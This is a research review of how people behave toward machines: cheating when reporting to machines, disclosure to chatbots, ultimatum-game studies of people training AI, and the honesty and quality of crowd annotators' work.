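An honest student can easily toss seven winners, so the researchers could not tell whether any particular student had lied. But honest people win half their tosses on average, so too many wins in a large group are a sign of lying. If *p* is the share of tosses that a group reports as wins, then:

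cheating rate = 2*p* − 1

For example, about 50 of every 100 tosses should lose. If a group reports 62 wins, its members have misreported about 12 of those 50 losses as wins, or 24% (2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24). The formula assumes that nobody lies to earn less.

| How students reported | Tosses reported as wins | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking to a person | 53.5% and 54.0% | 7% and 8% |
| Writing to a person | 55.9% | 12% |
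| Speaking to a machine | 60.1% | 20% |
| Writing to a machine | 62.0% and 61.3% | 24% and 23% |

Two rows have two figures because the researchers ran those versions in 2013 and again a year later with new students. The results barely changed, which makes a fluke unlikely. Whether students spoke or wrote made little difference. A recorded human voice did not make people much more honest either, so honesty seems to depend on whether a person is there when someone reports.

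A summary from the University of Michigan School of Information combines the groups and says that 9% cheated with a person and 22% with a machine. Those figures are shares of losing tosses, not of people, so the share of students who lied could be much higher if many changed only one or two results.

Students also told bigger lies to machines. About 5.5% of people would get eight or more winning tosses by chance. Among students who reported to a person, 8.4% claimed this many, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins were about equally common in both groups.

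Maréchal and colleagues conclude that people want to look honest in front of another person, so they keep their lies believable. They also asked 156 other people to imagine taking part, and these people expected to care less about making a good impression on the automated system than on a person. The students' attitudes to risk did not explain the results, and the students felt equally little time pressure with people and machines. Guilt may also play a part. In *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue that customers are more willing to behave badly towards a machine because they expect to feel less guilty.

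People who want to cheat may even seek out machines. In a second experiment, 380 new students reported ten tosses on a form and then chose how to report the next ten. About half chose the form again, and the rest called a person. Students were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each additional win they had claimed. Some of those wins were genuine, so the connection between lying and choosing a machine is probably stronger than this.

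The machines in these experiments were very simple and could not react to a suspicious claim. Human experimenters also welcomed every student and paid out the money, so students who lied were lying to people through a machine. They might have been more honest with a machine that seemed to notice what they were doing. According to earlier research summarized in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people cheat less near a robot or digital avatar that shows awareness of the situation than they do alone, even if it cannot intervene. Maréchal and colleagues mention another study in which being watched by a human-like robot reduced cheating about as much as being watched by a person.

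### Telling a machine private things

Researchers have suspected since the early days of computing that people would tell a machine things they hide from each other. *It's only a computer* (2014) argued that people would be less afraid to open up to a computer-generated interviewer and would try less hard to make a good impression. Survey research gives this idea some support. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) explains that people may be more forthcoming about sensitive topics when they answer an automated survey alone than when a human interviews them.

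A small experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues points the other way. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes how 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, which followed the same script of questions about subjects such as health, work and social life. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. People wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting.

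Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban concludes that the introduction made people more open, whether or not they believed it. But each person met both chatbots, so some may have guessed the purpose of the experiment. The main measure of disclosure was the number of words, and a long answer about a gym routine may reveal less than a short one about an illness. The answers to Chatbot D12 were shorter but expressed stronger emotions.

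PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* reports on a larger experiment, in which 334 people had personal conversations with a partner. The researchers described the partner as either human or AI, regardless of which it actually was. Those who thought it was an AI also wrote shorter replies, and they felt less close to it. The researchers suggest that these participants were less motivated, so the shorter replies may reflect less effort rather than more secrecy.

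The partner's behaviour may matter too. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, which seems to describe the same research, found that the AI's replies revealed more about their supposed author than the humans' did, and that people felt closer to partners who revealed more.

The survey and chatbot findings can both be true because the studies measure different things. Suppose a woman writes 80 words about her weekend to "Sam" and doesn't mention alcohol, then writes "Mostly stayed in, drank too much" to the chatbot. A researcher counting words would say she opened up more to the human, while one counting embarrassing facts would say the opposite. The survey research is mostly about embarrassing facts, so people may be franker with machines about things they are ashamed of, even if they say less to machines overall.

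Making a machine more conversational may undo part of this advantage. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* describes research by Rhim and colleagues in which people told a chatbot more about themselves when it was more conversational, but also gave slightly more answers that made them look good.

Doubts about who is answering can also make it harder to detect a real difference between typed conversations with humans and with chatbots. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, participants rated how strongly they thought they had been chatting with a machine. The average rating was 5.9 among people who had used a chatbot, 5.1 among those who had talked to a human through a computer, and 3.1 among those who had talked to a human face to face.

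### Honesty while teaching

Hardly any of these experiments involved teaching, and none measured honesty while people taught a machine. The students at Stanford and in the Netherlands rated a computer tutor after the lesson, and nothing suggested that it would learn from their ratings. The students who tossed coins and the people who chatted about their lives were not teaching. Only the evaluators in the essay experiment gave feedback to learners who could use it, and those learners were human. In one version, 188 writers could revise their essays, and more concrete feedback led to larger improvements. Kind feedback can therefore still be useful if the evaluator also explains what to change.

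Teaching could make people more candid than they were in these experiments. Someone who only gives an opinion loses nothing by being nice, but a teacher who calls a learner's weak work fine can expect more of it. Teachers have this reason to be candid with a chatbot as much as with a child, if they think the chatbot will learn.

The setting probably matters as well. A person who rates a chatbot's reply during a conversation is much like the students who rated the computer they had just used. An annotator who compares two answers on a separate page is more like the evaluators whose comments stayed confidential, because the system that wrote the answers is not part of the conversation. If politeness inflates ratings, it should inflate chatbot users' ratings more than annotators'.

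Paid annotators also have to report truthfully on their own work. If a form asks whether they read both answers to the end, they may earn the same money for saying "yes" whether or not it is true, and nobody is watching. Judging by the students in Zurich, some people who would hesitate to tell a supervisor that lie will tell it on a form.

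## What changes when people know their choices will train an AI?

The students in Zurich lied more often to a machine that only recorded their answers. When a machine learns from people's answers, they have another reason to change them, because the answers may affect what the machine does later. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, Lauren Treiman, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, deliberately swipes past some social media videos so that the algorithm will recommend fewer like them. Swiping past a video for this reason is not quite the same as swiping because it is boring. The experience led Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool to test whether people choose differently when they know that an AI will learn from their choices.

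### Turning down money

The researchers used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and a second player accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. A person who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people respond to 24 offers to split $10. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another participant. They ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything below $4 as unfair. Of the 213 people in the analysis, 110 had read that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. A picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them in every round. The other 103 played the same game but were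 told nothing about training.

People who knew they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, but not more fair ones (p = .003 for the difference between the two effects). The effect on unfair offers was moderate, at a little over a third of a standard deviation.

Rejecting the offers cost little. The researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so accepting a $3 offer earned 15 cents, and only if that round was picked. If each amount appeared equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up an average of about 5 cents over the whole game. People who expected to meet the AI again could even gain money by rejecting unfair offers. The later session paid 15%, so if the AI had learned to offer $5 instead of $2, the bonus for accepting would rise from 30 to 75 cents.

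The second experiment removed this reason for some participants. One group of the 335 participants trained an AI for themselves, as before, another trained an AI that only other participants would meet, and a control group again heard nothing about training. People rejected unfair offers about as often when training the AI for others as for themselves (p = .69), and both groups rejected clearly more of them than the control group did. This time they also rejected more of the $4 offers, which the researchers had classed as fair.

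So a bigger bonus later can't be the main reason. But Treiman and colleagues point out that people who trained an AI for others may have expected other participants to return the favour, which an experiment without a later session could test. They also note that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake, so someone who gives up 15 cents to train an AI might not give up $15.

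The control group played the game without teaching anyone, so the experiments isolate the effect of knowing that an AI will learn from one's choices. They don't show whether people teach machines differently from how they teach each other, because no group was teaching a human. If people had been told that a new human player would study their answers to learn what to offer, they might have rejected just as many unfair offers, or more.

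Whether an offer came from an AI or a person also made no detectable difference. The difference was close to significant in one analysis of the first experiment (p = .051), but not in the second experiment (p = .52). Most earlier studies had found that people accept more unfair offers from a computer than from a human, though one found the opposite. Treiman and colleagues suggest that the human partners in their experiments were too anonymous to make participants angry. Participants saw only the outline of a person, whereas those in one earlier study sat across from an actor.

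### Two or three days later

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments on the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In all five, people who knew they were training an AI played in a way that would teach it to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit. As in 2023, some participants trained an AI for themselves and others trained one for other people, so some of the five experiments may not be new evidence.

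People often behave better when they feel watched, and a picture of a webcam could easily have that effect. In one variation, the researchers removed the picture from the screens of the people training the AI, who still gave up money by rejecting unfair offers, GovTech reports.

When participants returned two or three days later to play again, the researchers told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one before still played as they had in the first session, which had taken only about five minutes.

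### Training an AI to accept a bad deal

When an AI is learning to make offers, both selfish and fair-minded trainers have reason to reject low ones. To tell these motives apart, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, changed what the AI would learn. In three experiments, participants again responded to offers, but some knew that their responses would train an AI to respond to offers. In a later session, either they or other participants would make offers to that AI.

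Suppose a participant accepts an offer of $2. They get $2 now, and the AI may learn to accept $2 too, which would let them keep $8 when it is their turn to propose a split. If they reject the offer, they get nothing now and may also earn less later, because the AI may learn to reject low offers.

Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people who train an AI tend to rely on intuition and social norms rather than a deliberate plan to earn as much as possible. The rejections are good evidence against such a plan, but they may still have been deliberate. Someone could work out how much they would gain from an AI that accepts low offers and still not want to create one, because it would reward stingy people. Others may not have thought of the plan, since it depends on a role they would only play later. The researchers could tell these two groups apart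 by asking participants what offers they expected the AI to accept after its training.

### Why do people become stricter?

The simplest explanation is that people want AI systems to be fair and will give up a little money to make them so. This fits their behaviour when only strangers would meet the AI, and when accepting unfair offers would have earned them more. But Washington University in St. Louis notes that the researchers did not ask about motives in the 2024 experiments. In 2023 they also did not tell participants how the AI would learn. A participant who expected it to keep as much money as possible had a practical reason to reject low offers, because that would teach it that low offers earn nothing. One who expected it to learn what people think is fair might have rejected the same offers to show it that they were unfair.

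People do not always want to teach an AI to be fair. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to be racist, sexist and anti-Semitic, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. People with good intentions can also produce misleading data. In the article GovTech republished from the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, Treiman gives the example of people who drive more carefully than usual because they know they are training a self-driving car. The car might then never learn to run a yellow light, which could be dangerous in a city like St. Louis, where other drivers often do.

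Another possible explanation is that people felt observed. Removing the webcam picture is only partial evidence against this, because anyone who knows that an AI will learn from their answers also knows that someone is recording them. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) provides better evidence. In its first experiment, some people could choose whether to let their answers train an AI and whether to read how the AI would use them. Most agreed to the training, and most did not read the information. People who agreed without reading played much like people who had heard nothing about AI training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers.

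The people who agreed without reading the information did not become stricter, which suggests that knowing an AI would use their answers was not enough to make people stricter. However, people chose whether to read. Those who did may have cared more about fairness to begin with, and might have rejected more offers even without the information. The second experiment compared short and detailed explanations and found similar reading times and changes in behaviour, but this does not solve the problem. The researchers would have to choose at random who reads the information and make sure those people read it.

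The 2026 result matters outside the laboratory because many companies have to tell users that their data will train an AI. If most users agree without reading the notice, the average change may be small. Suppose reading it raises the share of unfair offers a person rejects from 50% to 70%, but only one person in five reads it. The average would then rise by 4 percentage points, and the data would mix choices from two groups with different standards.

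People might also reject unfair offers because they think a teacher ought to, whatever the AI learns from it. Someone who jaywalks when alone may wait for the green light beside a child, even if the child isn't looking. The instructions could have triggered such a norm just by mentioning training, or participants could have guessed that the researchers wanted them to set a good example. Kool told Washington University in St. Louis something similar, suggesting that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers without much thought about the consequences.

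This explanation and a wish for fair AI fit the 2025 experiments equally well, since both predict that people will reject unfair offers. Researchers could measure the norm directly with a method from *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), a study of AI systems that act for people. Participants read about a split of $10 and rate how socially appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Researchers could ask the same about a player whose answers will train an AI. If people rated rejection as more appropriate for that player than for an ordinary one, a norm about teaching would be a plausible cause.

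Treiman and colleagues attribute people's continued strictness in the later session to habit. People could no longer teach the AI by then, so a wish to teach it cannot explain why they were still strict. But the habit would have had to form remarkably quickly, in 24 choices. Participants may instead have remembered how they played and wanted to be consistent, or the first session may have changed their view of what counts as an acceptable offer. Some may not have believed that the training was over. A later session with a different game about fairness would help separate habit from a changed view of fairness, because a habit of rejecting low offers should not carry over to it, while a new view probably would.

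However, habit can't explain why people became stricter in the first place. It is still plausible that they wanted to teach fairness, or that they were doing what they thought a teacher should do. It is less plausible that they were reacting to being watched. All of this evidence comes from one team and one game.

### When an algorithm will decide for strangers

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) used a different game and got a less encouraging result. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, they put 322 people, mostly students, into pairs. One person in each pair made 30 choices between two ways of splitting money with the partner, who had no say. An algorithm used these choices to predict what the chooser would do in a 31st round, and its prediction determined what both earned in that round. The average participant earned about 13 euros, so the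 stakes were much higher than the few cents in Treiman's experiments.

All 161 choosers knew that they were training the algorithm. The groups differed in whether it would also decide for another pair of people in a later session, and in how its decisions would affect the chooser's pay. The table gives the share of selfish choices in the rounds where one option was better for the chooser and the other was better for the partner:

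| What the chooser knew about the algorithm | Selfish choices |
|---|---|
| It decides for this pair only | 66% |
| It also decides for a later pair | 68% |
| It also decides for a later pair, and the chooser gets a bonus of half the later chooser's pay | 73% |
| The same, but the bonus may be half the later partner's pay instead | 48% |
| It decides for this pair only, but may swap the chooser's and partner's pay | 58% |

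Telling people that the algorithm would also decide for strangers made no detectable difference. Neither did giving them a bonus that depended on the later chooser's pay. People became much less selfish (48% against 73%, p < .001) only when there was a 50% chance that their bonus would depend on the later partner's pay, so that a selfish algorithm could hurt them too. They also took about 41% longer over each choice. Klockmann and colleagues compare this setup to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose a society's rules without knowing their own place in it.

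Some of this generosity was self-interest, because about a tenth of the chooser's expected pay now depended on how the algorithm treated partners. Klockmann and colleagues argue that money does not explain all of it. They estimated how much weight choosers gave to the partner's pay, where 0 means none and 0.5 means as much as their own. The money alone should have raised the weight by about 0.1. When the chooser was worse off than the partner, the weight rose by 0.29, clearly more than that. When the chooser was better off, it rose by 0.16, close enough to 0.1 that money might explain the whole increase.

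In the last two rows of the table, people already risked getting the partner's pay. They were less selfish when a later pair of strangers was also involved (48% against 58%, p = .039), but this difference was no longer significant at the usual level after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Treiman's participants gave up money to train an AI for strangers, while the Frankfurt students apparently did not. The higher stakes may explain part of this. The games also differ. Rejecting an unfair offer punishes the person who made it, which can be satisfying, while a generous choice in the Frankfurt game only costs money. Another difference is that even the first group in the table was training an algorithm. If knowing this makes people fairer, it may have affected all five groups, and the comparison would not show it. The groups were also small enough, with 34 people in each of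 the first two, that the experiment could easily have missed a fall of ten percentage points in selfish choices.

In both designs, a person's choices seemed to strongly influence what the AI learned, but commercial systems usually learn from many people at once. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, tested whether this difference matters by using the same 30 choices and varying how many people trained the algorithm. Some choosers were its only source of data, some shared the training with one other person, and some with 99 others.

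People who shared the training chose significantly more selfishly than those who trained the algorithm alone. This could have been because they had a smaller financial incentive, since someone who supplies only 1% of the data has little control over what the algorithm will pay them. To check, Klockmann and colleagues included another group whose members each trained an algorithm alone, but for a different pair of people. These choosers had no financial stake in the algorithm's decision, but they were about as generous as people who trained one for their own pair. The researchers therefore think that sharing the training makes people feel less responsible.

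That explanation also fits the ultimatum game, where people trained an AI for others much as they did for themselves. The explanation suggests that the effect might shrink if participants learned that the AI would combine their answers with a million other people's. The companion study appeared in a journal in 2025 under a new title, *Artificial Intelligence, Distributional Fairness, and Pivotality*.

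### An AI as a partner

People often treat an AI partner in a game less generously than a human one when they haven't been told that the AI will learn from them. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games in pairs. ChatGPT could decide for one member of each pair, either at random or because that person had chosen to let it. That person still got the money, so anyone who treated ChatGPT badly left a human with less.

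In the trust game, a player decides whether to trust the partner with money that the partner may not return. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by not cooperating, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice only if the partner cooperates too. In the coordination game, players are rewarded when their choices match.

| Decision | Human partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
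|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Made the most common choice in the coordination game | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |

The differences are modest but consistent. They may be larger than in ordinary life, because each participant had to say what they would do with a human and with ChatGPT. When participants did not know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved about as they did with humans, although they expected other people to use ChatGPT. Personalising ChatGPT's decisions to match its user's preferences made no difference.

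This may be consistent with the 2023 experiments, in which people treated offers from an AI and from a human alike, because Treiman's participants only answered offers. Dvorak and colleagues had people make offers and also state the lowest offer they would accept. The offers people made were about 6% lower if ChatGPT would answer them, while the lowest offer they would accept was only about 1% higher when ChatGPT made it. People may accept roughly the same offers from a machine as from a person but take less care over what they offer a machine.

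People don't always treat AI agents worse than they treat humans, either. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. In an experiment with 1,152 students in China, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) found that the students cooperated as readily with AI agents as with humans if the agents acted fairly, but not if they acted selfishly or altruistically.

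These experiments measured how people treat an AI, not what they would teach it. Someone who offers ChatGPT less than they would offer a human might make a fairer offer if they knew ChatGPT would learn from it how to treat other people. Researchers could test this by having participants propose the splits and telling half of them that their offers will train an AI.

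## How do annotators behave when their work trains an AI?

The players in Treiman's ultimatum games saw a reminder in every round that their answers would train an AI. Annotators train AI systems for a living but usually don't see the system that learns from them.

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) set up a typical labelling job on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers watched a three-minute video, passed a quiz about it, and then clicked on the centre of every object of a certain kind in medical images. Each image contained 90 objects and took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, the next 9 cents, and so on down to 2 cents, which came to about $1.40 an hour. Employers on the site know workers only by a number and rarely communicate with them.

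Someone who compares chatbot answers has more to read, but also works through one item after another on a web page. Vollmer's volunteers repeated a demonstration when the robot copied it badly, but an annotator sees no reaction from the model, because it learns from the labels only later. Employers may also say little about the work. *Locating Risk* (2025) looked at how the people who design these tasks tell workers about upsetting material. Some designers feared content warnings would bias the answers, while others thought workers might shut down or quit without them.

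### Does a purpose make people work harder?

Chandler and Kapelner tested whether people work harder when they know what their work is for. They hired 2,471 workers in the United States and India, who did not know they were in an experiment. Some learned from a video that they were marking cancerous tumour cells for researchers who had more images than they could label, and were thanked for their help. Others marked the same cells, but their video called the cells "objects of interest" and gave no reason for the work. The rest got the same vague instructions, plus a warning that nobody would keep their labels.

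| | Purpose explained | No explanation | Told the labels would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Explaining the purpose made people more willing to start (p < .05) and to keep going (p < .001), but it did not clearly make them more careful. The last row of the table counts every worker equally. When every image counts equally, the explanation improved accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, which was not significant. When people were told that their labels would be discarded, they labelled about as many images as people who got no explanation, but their accuracy was 7.2 points lower.

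This carelessness may have had little to do with purpose, because people who knew their labels would be discarded rated the task about as meaningful as people who got no explanation. Another possible reason is that they knew nobody would check their clicks, and they earned the same money for sloppy work. The true drop in accuracy may be even larger, because more people quit in this group and the least careful may have been among them.

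The workers who were told about cancer research were also thanked, so the experiment can't show whether the purpose or the thanks kept them working. It also can't show how people respond to a machine learner, because none of the instructions mentioned one. Training an AI is also a purpose, but people may value it less than cancer research, and some may dislike it. A researcher could test whether the type of learner matters by telling some workers that their labels will teach software to find tumours and others that the labels will teach medical students.

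Accuracy also fell by about 14 points once people had labelled more than ten images. Chandler and Kapelner suspect that people who labelled that many were rushing, though boredom or tiredness could explain the drop.

Who checks the work may matter as well. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), people wrote captions that they expected either a human or ChatGPT to grade. ChatGPT graded all the captions and gave higher average scores to people who had expected a human. Nobody was learning from the captions, so the result reflects how people respond to a machine judge. But it suggests that annotators might take less care if they know their employer checks their work with software.

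### Do annotators hand the work to a chatbot?

An annotator who earns a fixed amount per task can earn more per hour by letting a chatbot do it. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 in June 2023 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They trained a program to tell ChatGPT's summaries from older ones that people had written, and ran it on 46 new summaries. It classed 21 of them (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) counting only those it rated at least 98% likely to be. The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Five workers wrote their summaries without pasting, and the program classed all five summaries as human-written.

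A month later, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the same task to 168 people on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. About a third of their summaries seemed to be AI-written. Both estimates are more than three years old, and the researchers deliberately chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

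Newer estimates of AI use in online surveys vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a series of surveys with 250 people and found AI-assisted answers in under 10% of cases on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from another company. Prolific built the tool and paid for the study, so it had an interest in the result.

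*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. It linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to records of 712,930 submissions on Prolific, made between December 2022 and February 2026. AI-assisted submissions were rare and came mostly from a few workers, but researchers routinely approved them. This method doesn't rely on workers admitting to AI use or on software that guesses whether AI wrote a text. However, it misses help from other chatbots, and people who let researchers read their chats may be more honest than average.

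Rare use could still be consistent with a survey that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, in which nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users admitted to using AI for some of their survey work. The survey counted people, while the linked histories counted submissions. If a third of workers use a chatbot, but each for only one task in 20, fewer than 2% of submissions involve AI.

Researchers often rely on hunches to spot AI-written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Among those 44, 28 mentioned a style that sounded like AI and 28 mentioned suspiciously fast work, but only five had used detection software. Six had kept AI-written answers in their data without treating them differently. Nine of the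 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

These studies looked mainly at written answers or surveys, so the rates they found may not apply to annotators who choose between two chatbot replies. Outside help is harder to detect there because a click has no writing style and requires no pasting. Annotators comparing two long replies also have good reason to ask a chatbot which is better, and the developer would then be collecting the chatbot's preference instead of the annotator's.

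Efforts to stop workers from using AI succeed only partly. In a second experiment with 720 people, Veselovsky's team asked some workers directly not to use AI and showed them the abstract as an image so that they could not copy the text. An estimated 15.9% of their summaries were AI-written, compared with 27.6% without these measures. But among summaries that seemed human-written, those from people who had been asked directly not to use AI contained fewer of the abstract's important terms. Asking workers afterwards whether they used AI is also unreliable. Of the 31 workers whose AI use was clear from evidence such as text pasted from ChatGPT's website, only 11 admitted it.

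Watching workers more closely can also make their work worse. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to sort images with AI suggestions, and an evaluator's feedback could earn them a longer contract. Workers followed the suggestions less often and performed worse when the evaluator could see how much they relied on AI. According to an earlier version of the paper (2025), about 30% of the workers Almog asked wanted that information left out of their feedback. Close monitoring may therefore discourage annotators from using help their employer wants them to use.

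None of this evidence suggests that people use chatbots because a machine will learn from their answers. Most of the people studied were answering researchers' questions, and they would gain just as much by saving time whoever the answers were for. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a trial registered for 2026, is meant to measure how payments and bonuses affect AI use.

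### Does the wording of the question change the label?

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people who say a dog is large often don't say that it breaks a rule against large dogs, although the second judgment follows from the first. The study used four invented codes, covering dress, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in meals.

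Some Mechanical Turk workers said whether each of three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation if the worker saw any of the features. Other workers read the rule and said whether the item broke it. For each code, 20 people judged each of 2,000 photographs or comments in each way.

People found fewer violations when they judged violations directly. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. In separate tests of each item, the two kinds of question produced significantly different results for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments.

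Part of the gap could come from combining three answers into one. Suppose people wrongly say "yes" 10% of the time, whatever the question. If the mistakes are independent, someone who answers three questions about a harmless meal has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of giving at least one wrong "yes", compared with 10% for someone who answers only one question about the rule.

This can't be the whole explanation, because people who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. But that comparison isn't quite fair either, because people who judged facts had to answer "yes" or "no" for every feature. People who judged violations selected features as reasons for their verdict, so they had little reason to select any if they had just called a meal acceptable.

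Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. When they told another group of workers the purpose of the facts, for example that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome", the workers' answers still differed from direct judgements of violation. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, rather than whether it violated the rule, made no significant difference. It also didn't matter whether people judged the violation before or after they considered the facts.

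The researchers suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt because wrongly saying that a dog breaks the rules could harm its owner, while wrongly calling it large would only misdescribe it.

The difference carried over to models trained on the labels. Models trained on factual labels reported too many violations and matched people's direct judgements less well. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% random errors to the labels or removing 50% to 95% of the training data.

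A chatbot developer could run into the same problem if an annotator says that an answer contains medical advice but not that it breaks a rule against medical advice. The difference between the two groups of workers is an effect of wording, because they answered different questions but did not differ in who would learn from them.

### Do people mark a text down because an AI wrote it?

Annotators who rate chatbot answers usually know that a machine wrote them. Researchers can test whether this affects the ratings by showing people the same text under different author labels.

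In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judged how well passages matched a literary style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw the AI's passages labelled as human work. People chose the AI's passages more often when the label said a human had written them. At first the human label named the French writer Raymond Queneau, whose reputation could have influenced people's choices. But the researchers found a similar effect with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when they compared "an award-winning AI" with "a human". Thirteen AI models showed the same bias, so using AI judges would not remove it.

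*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of authorship labels on ratings of short stories. Average ratings were 4.72 for stories labelled as human, 4.52 for stories labelled as AI and 4.37 for stories without a label. The gap between the human and AI labels was about a seventh of a standard deviation, and the experiment, with around 250 readers, was too small to rule out a real effect of that size. The task may also matter, because readers rating one story have less need of the label than readers choosing between passages, who may use it to settle a close decision.

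Researchers can't measure this bias by asking people to guess who wrote a text, because the guess may depend on how much they liked it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) argues that when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it. Part of its evidence comes from 230 people who rated ten poems before guessing whether a human or an AI had written each one. Other people in the same experiment saw author labels, but the human label always included a poet's name, so the effect of the labels may partly reflect the poet's fame.

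All these labels concerned the author, and a bias against AI authors is different from a bias against AI learners. Bias against AI authors may also matter less when annotators compare two chatbot answers, because if they mark both down equally, their choice stays the same. It matters more when they compare a chatbot's answer with a person's or rate a single answer with stars.

### Do people hold back when an AI might replace them?

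Annotators who rush or use a chatbot mostly do so to save time. Workers who may lose their jobs to the machine they are teaching have a different reason to teach it badly.

*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu et al., 2026) directly compared sharing knowledge with humans and with AI. Sixty-one professionals worked on a realistic problem from their field, such as a customer asking for a bigger discount than the participant was allowed to give. They wrote down what they would do and why, and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model then turned their answers into a list of reusable knowledge. The researchers asked some participants whether an organisation could share this material with human professionals, and asked others about sharing it with AI systems.

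Thirty of 31 people agreed to share with humans, but only 23 of 30 agreed to share with AI (p = .026). The gap is large, but the result is fragile, because if one fewer person had refused to share with AI, the difference would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .053). Participants made a similar choice about a real collection of professional knowledge, and the results were broadly consistent.

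Most participants agreed to share their knowledge, whether with an AI or with other people. Those who considered sharing with an AI worried more about losing control of their knowledge and being replaced, while those who considered sharing with humans thought more about helping others. Participants made this choice after they had already done the work, so the experiment shows that some people refuse to teach an AI, but not that people teach it badly.

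Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes an experiment in which Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li showed 971 Prolific users one of two videos. Half saw a video explaining that AI systems can learn from records of people's work, including their survey answers. The others saw a similar video that did not mention this. Of those who heard about AI training, 41% refused a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data, compared with 25% of the others.

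These participants made a real choice about money, and an AI that can answer surveys might replace them. But no participants were told that a human would learn from the data, so the extra refusals may partly reflect a general dislike of hearing that someone will reuse the data.

Evidence about teaching badly on purpose is weaker, because it comes mostly from what people say they would do. An earlier version of the study with 1,039 workers, *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), found that people who had heard about AI training said they would be more likely to refuse monitoring and to document less of their work. In interviews for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), one worker said they would be more reluctant to allow training if an AI could learn enough from their code to threaten their job prospects. Another did not mind, as long as someone had paid for the work.

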